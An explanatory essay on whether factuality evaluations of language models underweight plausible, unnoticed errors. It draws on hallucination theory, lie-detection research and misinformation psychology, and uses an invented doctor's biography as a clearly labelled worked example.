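# Do factuality evaluations underweight plausible errors that nobody checks?

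## What is a plausible, unremarkable error, and why do language models make them?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and some of what they produce is false. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. They use tests called *factuality evaluations* to measure how often a model hallucinates about the world or about a given source. The result is normally an error rate, which doesn't show whether a reader would have noticed the errors, and some errors are much easier to notice than others.

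Take a short biography of an invented doctor, in the style of a chatbot's answer:

> Ruth Tarrowby is a British rheumatologist who worked in Leeds. She took her medical degree at the University of Edinburgh in 1994 and won the 2011 Nobel Prize for Gardening. Her handbook for junior doctors advises starting arthritis patients on 10 mg of methotrexate a day. "Most patients will tell you what is wrong if you let them finish," she told a local newspaper when she retired in 2019.

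Four things in it are false. There is no Nobel Prize for Gardening. Tarrowby actually graduated in 1996. She never spoke the sentence in quotation marks. Her handbook lists the methotrexate dose as 10 mg a week, not 10 mg a day. Doctors prescribe it weekly for arthritis, and patients who took it daily by mistake have died.

The graduation year is a *plausible error*, a false statement that fits what the reader already expects. The prize is a *salient error*, which an ordinary reader would notice without checking. *Detectability* is the probability that a given reader, in a given setting, catches an error before relying on it. *Severity* is how much harm an error does if somebody believes it or acts on it.

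An error's plausibility, salience, consequences and chance of being caught can each change while the others stay the same. The wrong year and the wrong dose are about equally plausible to most readers, but the dose could kill a patient, while the year matters to almost nobody. If a pharmacist reads the dose, the chance of catching the error goes from close to zero to close to one, though the dose is just as dangerous. The year is not salient to a stranger, but an editor who checks every date against the university's records will find the error. Plausibility and salience are the hardest to separate, since implausible claims usually stand out to an attentive reader. But readers skim, and the gardening prize, though just as absurd, is much less likely to stand out in a list of thirty honours on the fourth page of a CV.

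The severity of an error doesn't depend on how false the statement is. Ehud Reiter, a specialist in computer-generated text, compares two medical errors in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025). If the summary of a consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the doctor may give the wrong care, but if it wrongly says that the patient's wife was vomiting, the error will probably have no consequences.

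Other researchers use "plausible" in other senses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found meanings in the literature ranging from "fluent" to "stated with unwarranted certainty". They chose confidence as their own criterion, reasoning that nearly all model output is now fluent and that a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. Confidence does affect whether readers notice an error, since a hedge such as "probably in 1994" can prompt them to check the records. But it does not make a claim believable, because a model can assert the Nobel Prize for Gardening as confidently as the medical degree.

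In a typical factuality evaluation of biographies, the evaluators write or collect prompts ("Tell me about Ruth Tarrowby") and run the model on them. They split each answer into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check alone, such as one date or one job title. A *grader*, either a person or another model, decides whether each claim is true. The score is the share of claims judged true. Tarrowby's biography has about ten claims (she is British, she is a rheumatologist, she worked in Leeds, and so on), of which six are true, so it scores 60%. Correcting any one of the four errors would raise the score to 70%.

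### The case against counting all errors alike

A reader laughs at the gardening prize and, with luck, distrusts the rest of the page, but copies the 1994 degree into a conference programme. If most harm comes from errors that people believe, an evaluation underweights those errors when it treats all errors alike or finds mainly the glaring ones. This thesis depends on the premise about where the harm comes from.

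Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that the main risk to what people know comes from subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers rather than obvious hallucinations, because their confident tone can convince experts as well as lay people. They call such output *careless speech*, which they define as text that answers a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of a list of defects. One example is a biography of one of the paper's lead authors, which ChatGPT wrote in 2023 in the style of a pirate. The mistake, less conspicuous than the pirate voice, is the place of birth, which the model probably got wrong because the real one was not publicly available.

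The concern about plausible errors is that their harm accumulates. One wrong birthplace does little harm to a single reader, but people repeat and publish such errors, later models are trained on them, and shared knowledge gradually gets worse.

Wachter and her co-authors argue from illustrations and do not count how often subtle errors do damage compared with gross ones. They concede that the harms are hard to measure. They also set aside later damage to individuals, such as financial loss, because they say existing law already deals with it. Their ranking therefore concerns harm to knowledge and public debate, and it would not settle how to rank a wrong drug dose. Careless speech is also a wider category than plausible error. It includes true answers that omit vital context, answers from a single school of thought, and answers without references. It also includes Bing's account of an indictment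 of Boris Johnson, a former British prime minister, which never happened and which a regular reader of British newspapers would have doubted at once.

By May 2026 the idea had appeared in general journalism. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* contrasted obvious, easily caught hallucinations with plausible citations and mostly correct summaries, whose errors users miss. It quoted Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, who calls the models "plausibility engines".

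Software is a clearer case because a machine does some of the checking. Developers often complain that a model invented a *method* (a named operation that a program can call on) or a library of code. Willison (2025), in the blog post *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, replied that no hallucination is less harmful. An invented method may look ordinary, but it produces an error message as soon as the developer runs the code. The developer can then fix the call or paste the message back into the chatbot, and some systems run and repair the code unaided. Willison thinks the real danger is code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing. He points out that prose has no such automatic check, so readers need a critical eye and some skill at fact-checking. In the terms above, an invented method and an invented quote are both plausible, but the method's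 detectability is close to one, while the quote's depends on whether anybody checks it.

Willison was scornful of developers who lose faith in the tools after meeting an invented method. Chris Krycho, another programmer, answered a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He agreed that such errors are the least dangerous but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a model that gets wrong something as basic as whether a method exists will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so developers are right to lose confidence in it. Visible errors do little harm themselves, but they are still worth counting because they are a sign of subtler ones.

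Krycho's inference is sound only if visible and hidden errors rise and fall together. They may well do so across similarly built models. But a developer could also train a model until it stopped inventing methods but made as many hidden errors as before, and its clean-looking output would then falsely reassure people. Whether the two kinds of error move together has to be measured, and the answer affects whether an evaluation can use salient errors as a proxy for plausible ones.

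Running the code does not always expose the error, either. Programmers install shared code as *packages* from public registries, and models sometimes name packages that do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran about 40,000 programming prompts through each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Usually the installation fails and the developer notices the mistake. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. Installing a package under one of those names then succeeds. After Churilov's runs, someone published malware under at least one of them. Willison is therefore right about the great majority of cases, but in the rest an attacker has hidden an error that the developer would otherwise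 have noticed, even though the model's output is the same.

### Why the errors look ordinary

Developers first train a model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which later stages of training turn into an assistant. During pretraining, the model learns to assign high probability to continuations typical of the training text. After "She took her medical degree at the University of Edinburgh in", the typical continuation is a year that suits a living doctor. If the training text never mentioned when Tarrowby graduated, the model still spreads probability over years around 1994 and assigns almost none to 1724 or "Tuesday", so its output has the right form whether or not it is true.

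Models favour likely-looking text even where probability ought to be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the training objective that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, and tested this on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers. GPT-4 decoded messages with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure current systems.

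The best theory of which facts models get wrong comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has seen enough text can get new cases right, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but anyone who saw just one of those answers would have had no reason to question it.

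The same team put a number on the problem in a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Take all the statements of birthdays in the training text, and count the ones about people whose birthday comes up exactly once. Their share of the total is the *singleton rate*. In a simplified setting, a base model's error rate on birthday questions is at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday statements are one-offs, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is

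error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday), and δ is the model's *miscalibration*: the gap between the total probability the model puts on the answers it rates as likely and the actual frequency of those answers in the distribution behind the training text. Suppose the text holds 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them one-offs. The term in W takes off half a percentage point and the term in N about one and a half, which leaves a floor of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With one million statements and the same 20% of one-offs, the term in N swells to nearly 12 points and the floor drops below 8%. The result has force only for large bodies of text, which is what developers use.

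The number of people whose birthdays appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen just once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others don't appear at all. The model could have learned the birthdays that appear once, but if it answers about the missing ones it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

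The simplified setting assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the model is asked questions from the same distribution as those in that text. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is picked at random, independently of every other answer, and can be written only one way. Kalai and colleagues note that mistakes in the text or several wordings for a fact would, if anything, raise the error rate. Poor calibration can lower the error rate below what the bound would require of a calibrated model. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on very simple models, which choose each item from the previous one alone, after training each on 10,000 facts about films. Hallucination rose from about zero to about 50% as the share of one-off facts went from zero to 100%. That slope is half of what one would expect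 from the shorthand "at least the singleton rate". It is still consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the share of one-off facts. Miao and Kearns warn that the coefficients vary considerably between models and datasets, and they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect.

All of this concerns base models. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state that hallucination is inevitable only for these models, since a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that later training should ideally remove the errors of pretraining but does not fully succeed. Later stages, which include training on human ratings, change how readily a model guesses, and a chatbot with a search engine can look things up, so the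 error rate of a chatbot in use cannot be inferred from a singleton rate.

The theory does indicate where errors start. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the first version of the result, found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, those that follow a rule. Readers know many of the same rules, so they can reject a Nobel Prize for Gardening without looking it up, and a model that has learned the rule seldom produces such a prize. No rule gives the year Ruth Tarrowby graduated, so the model can't infer the date and the reader has no reason to doubt a wrong one. This point about readers is an inference from the theory, not part of the proof, which assumes that the model's output is plausible and concerns how much of it is false.

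The match is imperfect. The singleton argument would predict few invented references to books and articles, since authors and libraries list real ones many times, yet such references have been a notorious source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Readers can also catch some errors without outside knowledge. In November 2025 the team asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. All three were wrong, and one answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which sounds like a real fund but contains no word beginning with B.

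### Where an evaluation can underweight an error

An evaluation can underweight plausible errors at four points, the earliest of which is the choice of cases. Suppose the evaluators build a *user-flagged sample*, a test set drawn from conversations in which users reported a factual error. Somebody had to notice each of those errors, so the sample will include errors like the gardening prize but mostly miss ones like the graduation year. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), more than half of the users who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them chiefly by the poor quality of the content, and others mentioned a clash with common sense. One participant had not noticed any but could not rule out having encountered some. Evaluators who draw their prompts from elsewhere avoid this particular filter.

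A grader can easily catch a wrong year if a reliable page gives the right one. An invented quote is harder to catch because no page contradicts it. If the grader accepts the quote, it counts as a true claim, and the score for Tarrowby's biography rises from 60% to 70%. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed that human evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks grew denser, so they accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models acting as checkers flagged 87.5% of the texts with obvious planted errors, and they flagged more of the texts with subtle errors (81.6%) than of those with moderate ones (76.7%).

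Evaluations usually give equal weight to every error the grader finds, which is not obviously unfair to plausible errors. A grader who finds all four of Tarrowby's errors gives the wrong year as much weight as the prize, which is more than most readers would give it. Anyone who objects has to argue that equal weight is still too little, because the year goes on to mislead people and the prize does not. But a date that nobody checks may also be a date that nobody uses, so the error may do little harm. Reiter argues that a system with more errors can be the better one if fewer of them do damage. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but call it impractical because the harm differs with the problem, the application and the users. Weighting also cannot help with an error that never entered the sample or that the grader passed as true.

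Finally, evaluators may record which errors were subtle and which were glaring but still publish a single figure. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences and found that most measure a single undifferentiated error rate. Two models can each score 60% on Tarrowby, one with four absurd prizes and the other with four wrong doses, and a table that reports only accuracy will show them as equal.

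## What does research on lying say about when people doubt a statement?

A reader who never doubts Ruth Tarrowby's graduation year will catch the error only if they happen to see the right year later. Researchers have studied what makes people doubt statements for decades, but mostly with lies. Their findings explain fairly well why readers would accept the wrong year but doubt the gardening prize. It is less certain that the findings apply to chatbots, whose errors usually aren't attempts to deceive.

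### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people believe what others tell them unless something prompts them not to. He set out this *truth-default theory* in a 2014 paper. Targow (2020) submitted the paper to the Supreme Court of California as an exhibit in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, part of a murder appeal. In the *truth-default state*, it never occurs to a listener that a statement might be a lie, so the listener believes it without deciding whether to trust it. Levine distinguishes this state from *truth-bias*, the tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. Truth-bias also appears in people who know they are supposed to be judging honesty.

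Listeners believe a statement by default until something triggers doubt. Levine's paper lists five kinds of trigger, but there may be others. The speaker may have an obvious motive to lie, or may look shifty. The message may contradict itself or something the listener already knows. Or a third party may warn the listener. A trigger that is strong enough to cross a first threshold makes the listener suspicious, and the listener starts looking for evidence. Concluding that the speaker lied takes enough evidence to cross a second, higher threshold. Suspicion does not last indefinitely, so a listener who finds nothing goes back to believing. For example, an editor might doubt the date of Tarrowby's 1994 degree, find nothing in a two-minute search, and then believe the date again and print it.

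Targow, a defence lawyer, drew on the theory's account of what happens when nothing triggers doubt. The trial court's ruling had in effect delayed the defence's opening statement until the prosecution had finished. Targow argued that the jurors therefore had nothing to compare a key witness's answers against when they heard them, and no reason to doubt them. Although this is advocacy rather than evidence, a reader who meets a plausible error is in much the same position.

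The most direct evidence for the default comes from experiments by David Clare, which Levine summarises. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either in person or on video. Clare asked some of them to list their thoughts before anyone had raised the subject of honesty, and fewer than 5% mentioned it. People don't write down every thought, so they may still have been checking at some lower level. Levine (2021) also notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

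### Why overall accuracy hides missed lies

If people mostly believe what they hear, they will be right about most truths and wrong about many lies. Levine and his colleagues call this the *veracity effect*, meaning that whether a message is true predicts whether people judge it correctly.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the main meta-analysis of lie detection, combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers. Judges correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Their average accuracy was 54%, when guessing would have given about 50%, which is a respectable margin compared with other effects in social psychology.

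These judges knew that some of the speakers were lying. They met each speaker briefly, as a stranger, and had no training or special aids. Usually half the messages were lies, far more than in most conversation. Levine thinks that people who aren't prompted to judge honesty detect almost no lies in real time, so 47% may overstate how many they catch.

The share of lies matters because of a formula that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, the *Park–Levine model*:

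overall accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

Suppose a judge believes 70% of truths and catches 40% of lies. If half of the statements are true, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If 95% are true, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.685. The results for 1,000 statements are as follows.

| | Half true | 95% true |
|---|---|---|
| Truths believed | 350 | 665 |
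| Truths doubted | 150 | 285 |
| Lies caught | 200 | 20 |
| Lies missed | 300 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 68.5% |

The judge's accuracy has risen by 13.5 points, but the judge is no better at spotting lies and still believes 60% of them. The judge's doubts are also correct much less often, falling from 200 of 350 (57%) when half of the statements are true to 20 of 305 (7%) when 95% are true. In the second case, somebody who believed everything would score 95%, well ahead of the judge, while catching no lies.

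That last figure is the core of Levine's case that the default is useful. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first took truth-bias for lazy thinking and only later came to think it usually leads people to correct beliefs. By the same arithmetic, a reader can judge nearly every claim in a chatbot's answers correctly while catching almost none of its errors.

General warnings have the same problem. According to Levine, telling people that they may hear lies makes them catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out when half of the messages are lies. Suppose a warning moves each of the judge's figures by ten points, to 60% of truths believed and 50% of lies caught. With half of the statements true, accuracy stays at 55%. With 95% true, it falls to 59.5%, because the judge catches five more lies in every thousand statements but doubts 95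 more truths. If a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes worked like this, it would do more harm than good unless the five extra errors caught were serious.

### How lies come to light

Outside the laboratory, people can draw on more than a speaker's behaviour to detect a lie. In 2002, Park, Levine and their colleagues asked students to recall how they had discovered a lie. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they knew, often hours, weeks or months later. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* report a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues came from this kind of information and 17% from the speaker's behaviour. One later study did not find this difference.

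People may be more likely to remember lies they discovered dramatically, so Sánchez and colleagues had students report lies as they found them. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 41 of them (61%) without suspecting anything beforehand, and 83% of the clues that exposed those 41 were unrelated to the speaker's behaviour. When the students had been suspicious first, 42% of the clues they mentioned were behavioural, so a speaker's manner may matter more for raising suspicion than for resolving it. The students discovered only 43% of all the lies within ten minutes.

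The sample is small and contains only lies that somebody discovered. Like a sample of errors flagged by users, it misses the ones nobody noticed. Five more students signed up but reported nothing. Four of them later explained that they had not discovered any lies in ten weeks, though they may have heard some without noticing.

Experiments confirm that outside information helps people detect lies, and that a speaker's manner can distract them from it. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told some judges what incentive each speaker had to lie. In one of the experiments, as Sánchez and colleagues recount, judges who knew only the incentives were right 97% of the time, compared with 76% for those who could also watch the speakers and 51% for those who could only watch.

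Whether a statement seems suspicious depends on what the reader knows. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, gives the example of an article that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. An outsider would conclude that people are bad at detecting lies, but Levine, who knows the literature, notices that the figure is three standard deviations below the average and wonders what went wrong. The pharmacist reading the methotrexate dose also has the background knowledge to notice an unusual figure.

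### The rival account: epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people must have evolved ways of filtering what they hear, because communication could not have lasted if listeners were easy to exploit. They reject the idea that people believe first and check only when prompted. Some filters assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, while others compare the content with what the listener already believes. Most of this filtering happens without effort or awareness. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another to avoid collisions only because everyone stays slightly alert.

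Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to persuade people who were not already inclined to agree. On this view, people usually err by rejecting true claims that clash with their beliefs, and gullibility is comparatively rare.

The two camps disagree about how to read some of the same experiments. Levine draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people interrupted while learning invented definitions tended to remember false ones as true, which suggests that people first believe a statement and need extra effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no basis for vigilance, because they had no beliefs about these definitions and no reason to care whether they were true.

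Levine's list of triggers for suspicion includes a conflict between a message and what the listener knows. Such a conflict can only arouse suspicion if the listener's mind has already compared the two, at least roughly. Truth-default theorists must therefore accept some background checking of content, as Sperber does, but the two sides still disagree about how much there is and whether belief comes before it. Clare's thought-listing results can't settle this, because the vigilance Sperber describes would seldom appear in a list of conscious thoughts.

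For plausible errors, it hardly matters whether Levine or Sperber is right, because readers accept the error on either account. On Levine's, they accept Tarrowby's wrong graduation year because nothing triggers suspicion. On Sperber's, they do check it, but 1994 fits everything they know about a doctor who retired in 2019. Both accounts also imply that readers will accept a falsehood on a subject where they have no expectations. The accounts differ on the gardening prize. Vigilance should catch that error routinely, while on Levine's theory it must first be jarring enough to interrupt the reader's default of believing.

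Sánchez and colleagues also describe a third account, by the psychologist Chris Street, in which truth-bias is an informed guess. People use evidence about the particular statement when they have it, and otherwise rely on what they know about statements in general, which is that most are true. Street and his colleagues found that participants used this general knowledge more as the specific clues became less reliable. If that is right, a reader who accepts an unverifiable date from a chatbot is making an informed guess, which may or may not be a good one.

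### When it pays not to check

Checking costs time, so in the simplest case it is worth doing only if

probability of error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a conference organiser thinks there is a 5% chance that Tarrowby's graduation year is wrong. A mistake in the programme would cost £20 in apologies and a correction slip, so the expected loss is £1. Asking the university would take ten minutes, worth £5, so the organiser should print the year without asking. Now suppose a doctor thinks there is only a 1% chance that the methotrexate dose is wrong, but values the harm from a fatal mistake at £1 million. The expected loss is £10,000. If looking up the dose also costs £5, the doctor should look it up unless the chance of error is below one in 200,000.

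The rule assumes that a check would find the error. A check might not expose the invented quotation, because the newspaper's archive may be incomplete and Tarrowby may not answer letters. If a search has only a 20% chance of exposing a false quote, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. Skipping the search then becomes more reasonable, even though the false quote may be more damaging than the error in the year.

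In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine calls assessing every incoming piece of information "an unthinkable burden". Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people can detect a lie unconsciously, and become aware of it only when being deceived would do them more harm than showing distrust. Asking a colleague for proof of her degree, for example, is rude. By this reasoning, people should question a chatbot more freely than they question each other, because they don't have to worry about offending it.

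The argument for not checking fails when the person who decides whether to check would bear only part of the loss from an error. If 1,000 people read the same wrong year and each stands to lose £1 on average, their combined expected loss is £1,000, so a single £5 check would be well worth making if the result were shared. But each reader compares £5 with a private loss of £1 and reasonably skips the check. As the wrong year spreads, more sources seem to confirm it, and the next reader has less reason to look it up. In the dose example, most of the harm falls on a patient who never saw the text.

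The calculation of whether to check also fails when readers misjudge the probability of error. Most people estimate how often a chatbot is wrong from the mistakes they have noticed. If they notice one in ten errors, a true error rate of 5% looks like 0.5%, which leads them to skip checks they should make. Plausible errors therefore mislead the reader and also make the source look more reliable than it is.

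### From liars to language models

Levine's theory is about deception. He defines honest communication as communication without deceptive purpose, intent or awareness, so an honest statement can be inaccurate. By that definition, the mistakes in Tarrowby's biography are honest, provided that nobody built or prompted the chatbot to mislead. A reader can be right that the answer is honest and still get the wrong year from it.

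The theory's numbers therefore don't transfer to written errors. The Park–Levine formula is only a weighted average, so it still works with errors in place of lies, but researchers would have to measure both accuracies again. Bond and DePaulo's 47% depends partly on nervous speakers and strained voices, which written text lacks.

Two of Levine's five triggers, motive and demeanor, are also much weaker when the statement comes from a chatbot. A chatbot has no apparent motive to get a graduation year wrong, so readers lack the clue that gave Bond's judges near-perfect accuracy. It also gives no cues such as blushing or hesitation. The remaining triggers are contradictions in the text, conflicts with what the reader already knows, and warnings. A plausible error in a coherent answer does not set off the first two of these.

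Levine (2026) extends his theory to AI in *Automated Trust*. He starts with students who handed in references that a model had invented, and argues that people don't consider whether information is true unless something triggers them to, which leaves them open to misinformation. He calls fact-checking the gold standard. The essay applies the theory but doesn't test whether readers treat a chatbot's mistakes as they treat a person's lies.

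*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports an experiment in which 154 people gave 918 ratings of news fragments. Humans wrote some of the fragments, and models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, wrote the others. Participants rated how legitimate each fragment seemed and how likely a machine was to have written it. On average, neither rating differed significantly between human and machine text. But asking people to rate legitimacy is itself a trigger in Levine's sense. Participants also judged whole fragments, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a false detail in otherwise sound text.

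The best evidence comes from researchers who were not testing the theory. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the early conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed assistants that had always been right 67% of the time and assistants that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and the researchers concluded that track record had made no difference.

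This is roughly what truth-default theory would predict, since trust began high and fell only when participants saw evidence from outside the conversation that the assistant was wrong. The results also support the concern about misjudged probabilities, because five conversations with an assistant that was always wrong did not teach people to distrust it. In a further experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so there was no sign that people doubted AI more freely, as they should if the lack of social consequences makes doubt easier.

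Vigilance theorists can find some support here too. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped assistants only when participants had been very confident of their own answers beforehand. Those participants had firm beliefs to check the argument against. But everyone in the study knew which claim was in question and had up to five minutes to argue about it. A reader of Tarrowby's biography would have to pick out the wrong year unaided, from a sentence that is mostly about something else.

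## Which false details do readers miss?

Hardly anyone reading about Ruth Tarrowby could know that she graduated in 1996, so most readers will probably miss the wrong year. But people also miss errors about things they do know. When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

### Wrong names that nearly fit

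Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this *Moses illusion* in 1981. According to a later paper, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then asked four distorted ones. On average, participants answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong, even though they had the relevant knowledge.

In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, put the wrong name first ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether each was true. Participants still gave the mistaken answer 26.5% of the time, and it isn't clear whether the new task or the new position of the name helped. Participants in both experiments knew that something might be wrong, and in the second their whole task was to judge truth. Someone who wants a speaker's biography for a conference programme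 is also thinking about other things, so they may be more likely to miss an error.

Readers miss some wrong names but notice others. *The Moses illusion* reports that the illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. According to the best-supported explanation, which the paper also describes, readers first compare a sentence roughly with what they know, and inspect the wording closely only if they find a mismatch. Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass the rough comparison, so readers never inspect the wording closely.

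If dates and doses work the same way, readers can miss errors even when they know the correct detail. A classmate who graduated with Tarrowby in 1996 might notice that "1924" is wrong but miss "1994". A pharmacist knows that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly and would almost certainly catch "10 mg a day" when checking a prescription, but might miss it when skimming a colleague's biography.

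In *Memory and the Moses illusion* (2010), Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh found that when participants failed to notice an error in a question, they became more likely to give that error as an answer in a later general-knowledge test. This happened even when they had known the right answer beforehand.

### False details about things people saw

People can also absorb false details about events they witnessed. In a series of experiments, Loftus, Miller and Burns (*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, 1978) showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident, then gave some of them misleading information about it. Those people remembered the slides less accurately. A typical participant in this kind of study sees a stop sign, reads a question that mentions a yield sign, and later remembers a yield sign. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*.

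In one version of the stop-sign experiment, 40% of participants went along with the false detail and the rest resisted it. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) suspected that the difference was whether people noticed that the detail conflicted with what they had seen. They showed students slides of a thief taking a woman's wallet, then had them read an account of the scene, supposedly by a graduate student. The students thought their job was to judge its writing style.

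In the first of four experiments, half of the 180 students read an account with nine false details. When the researchers tested them on seven of these, the misled students chose the wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with 29% for students whose account left those details out. They were also more confident in their wrong answers. Some remembered things that existed only in the account. For example, 24% said they had seen a display of shoes in a shop window, compared with 8% of the others.

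The next two experiments measured noticing directly. The account now had one false detail, which was that the victim's red-haired friend had short black hair. Right after the students read it, the experimenter asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies with the slides. Among 120 students who read at their own pace, 12% of the slower half mentioned the hair, but only one person in the faster half did. The researchers then told another 90 students to read either slowly or quickly. Among these students, 11% of the slow readers mentioned the hair, and none of the fast readers did. In the final experiment, 63% of slow readers and 48% of fast readers correctly remembered the hair as red when given two colours to choose from.

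Tousignant and his colleagues concluded that a false detail is more likely to change a person's memory if the person does not immediately notice the conflict. This is the *discrepancy detection principle*. The figures fit the principle only loosely. If an extra 11% of slow readers noticed the error and therefore answered correctly instead of guessing, accuracy should have risen by about six points, but it rose by 15. Slow readers may have noticed more than they mentioned, or the gap may be due to chance, since each group had only about 90 people.

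Few people noticed at all. Almost nine in ten careful readers failed to mention a change of hair colour in someone they had seen minutes earlier. Even the "fast" readers were not skimming, since they took nearly eight seconds over each sentence, or roughly 140 words a minute, which is slower than most adults read.

The position of a detail matters too. Tousignant and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of Loftus's in which the experimenter asked some witnesses whether a tall intruder with a moustache had spoken to the professor, and asked others directly about the moustache's colour. The intruder had no moustache, and the first group was more likely to remember one. *Self-delivered misinformation* also reports that misinformation takes hold more easily when it concerns peripheral details rather than central ones. Both findings apply to Tarrowby's graduation year, which is a minor fact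 at the end of a clause about something else.

Tousignant and colleagues expected false details to be most dangerous when people read with moderate attention, because they absorb the detail without examining it. Someone who reads with almost no attention will not take in the detail, and someone who reads very closely will probably notice the conflict. Most people probably read an answer they have asked for with moderate attention.

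Loftus (2005), in *Planting misinformation in the human mind*, points out that false memories can form even when a witness notices that an account conflicts with what they remember, because the witness may decide that the account is right and their own memory is wrong. A confident chatbot could have the same effect on someone who half remembers the correct date.

### How an obvious error can protect a reader

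In 1979 Loftus tested what happens when one of the false details is blatant. Participants saw slides of a theft involving a red wallet, then read an account supposedly written by a psychology professor. The account called the wallet brown and contained three subtler errors. The participants rejected the brown wallet, and those who did were also less likely to accept the subtler errors than people whose account had no blatant one. Loftus thought the obvious mistake had made them distrust the whole account and read it more closely.

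A second experiment showed that the order mattered. When participants read the blatant contradiction only after the subtler errors, it did not protect them from believing those errors. They apparently did not reconsider what they had already accepted.

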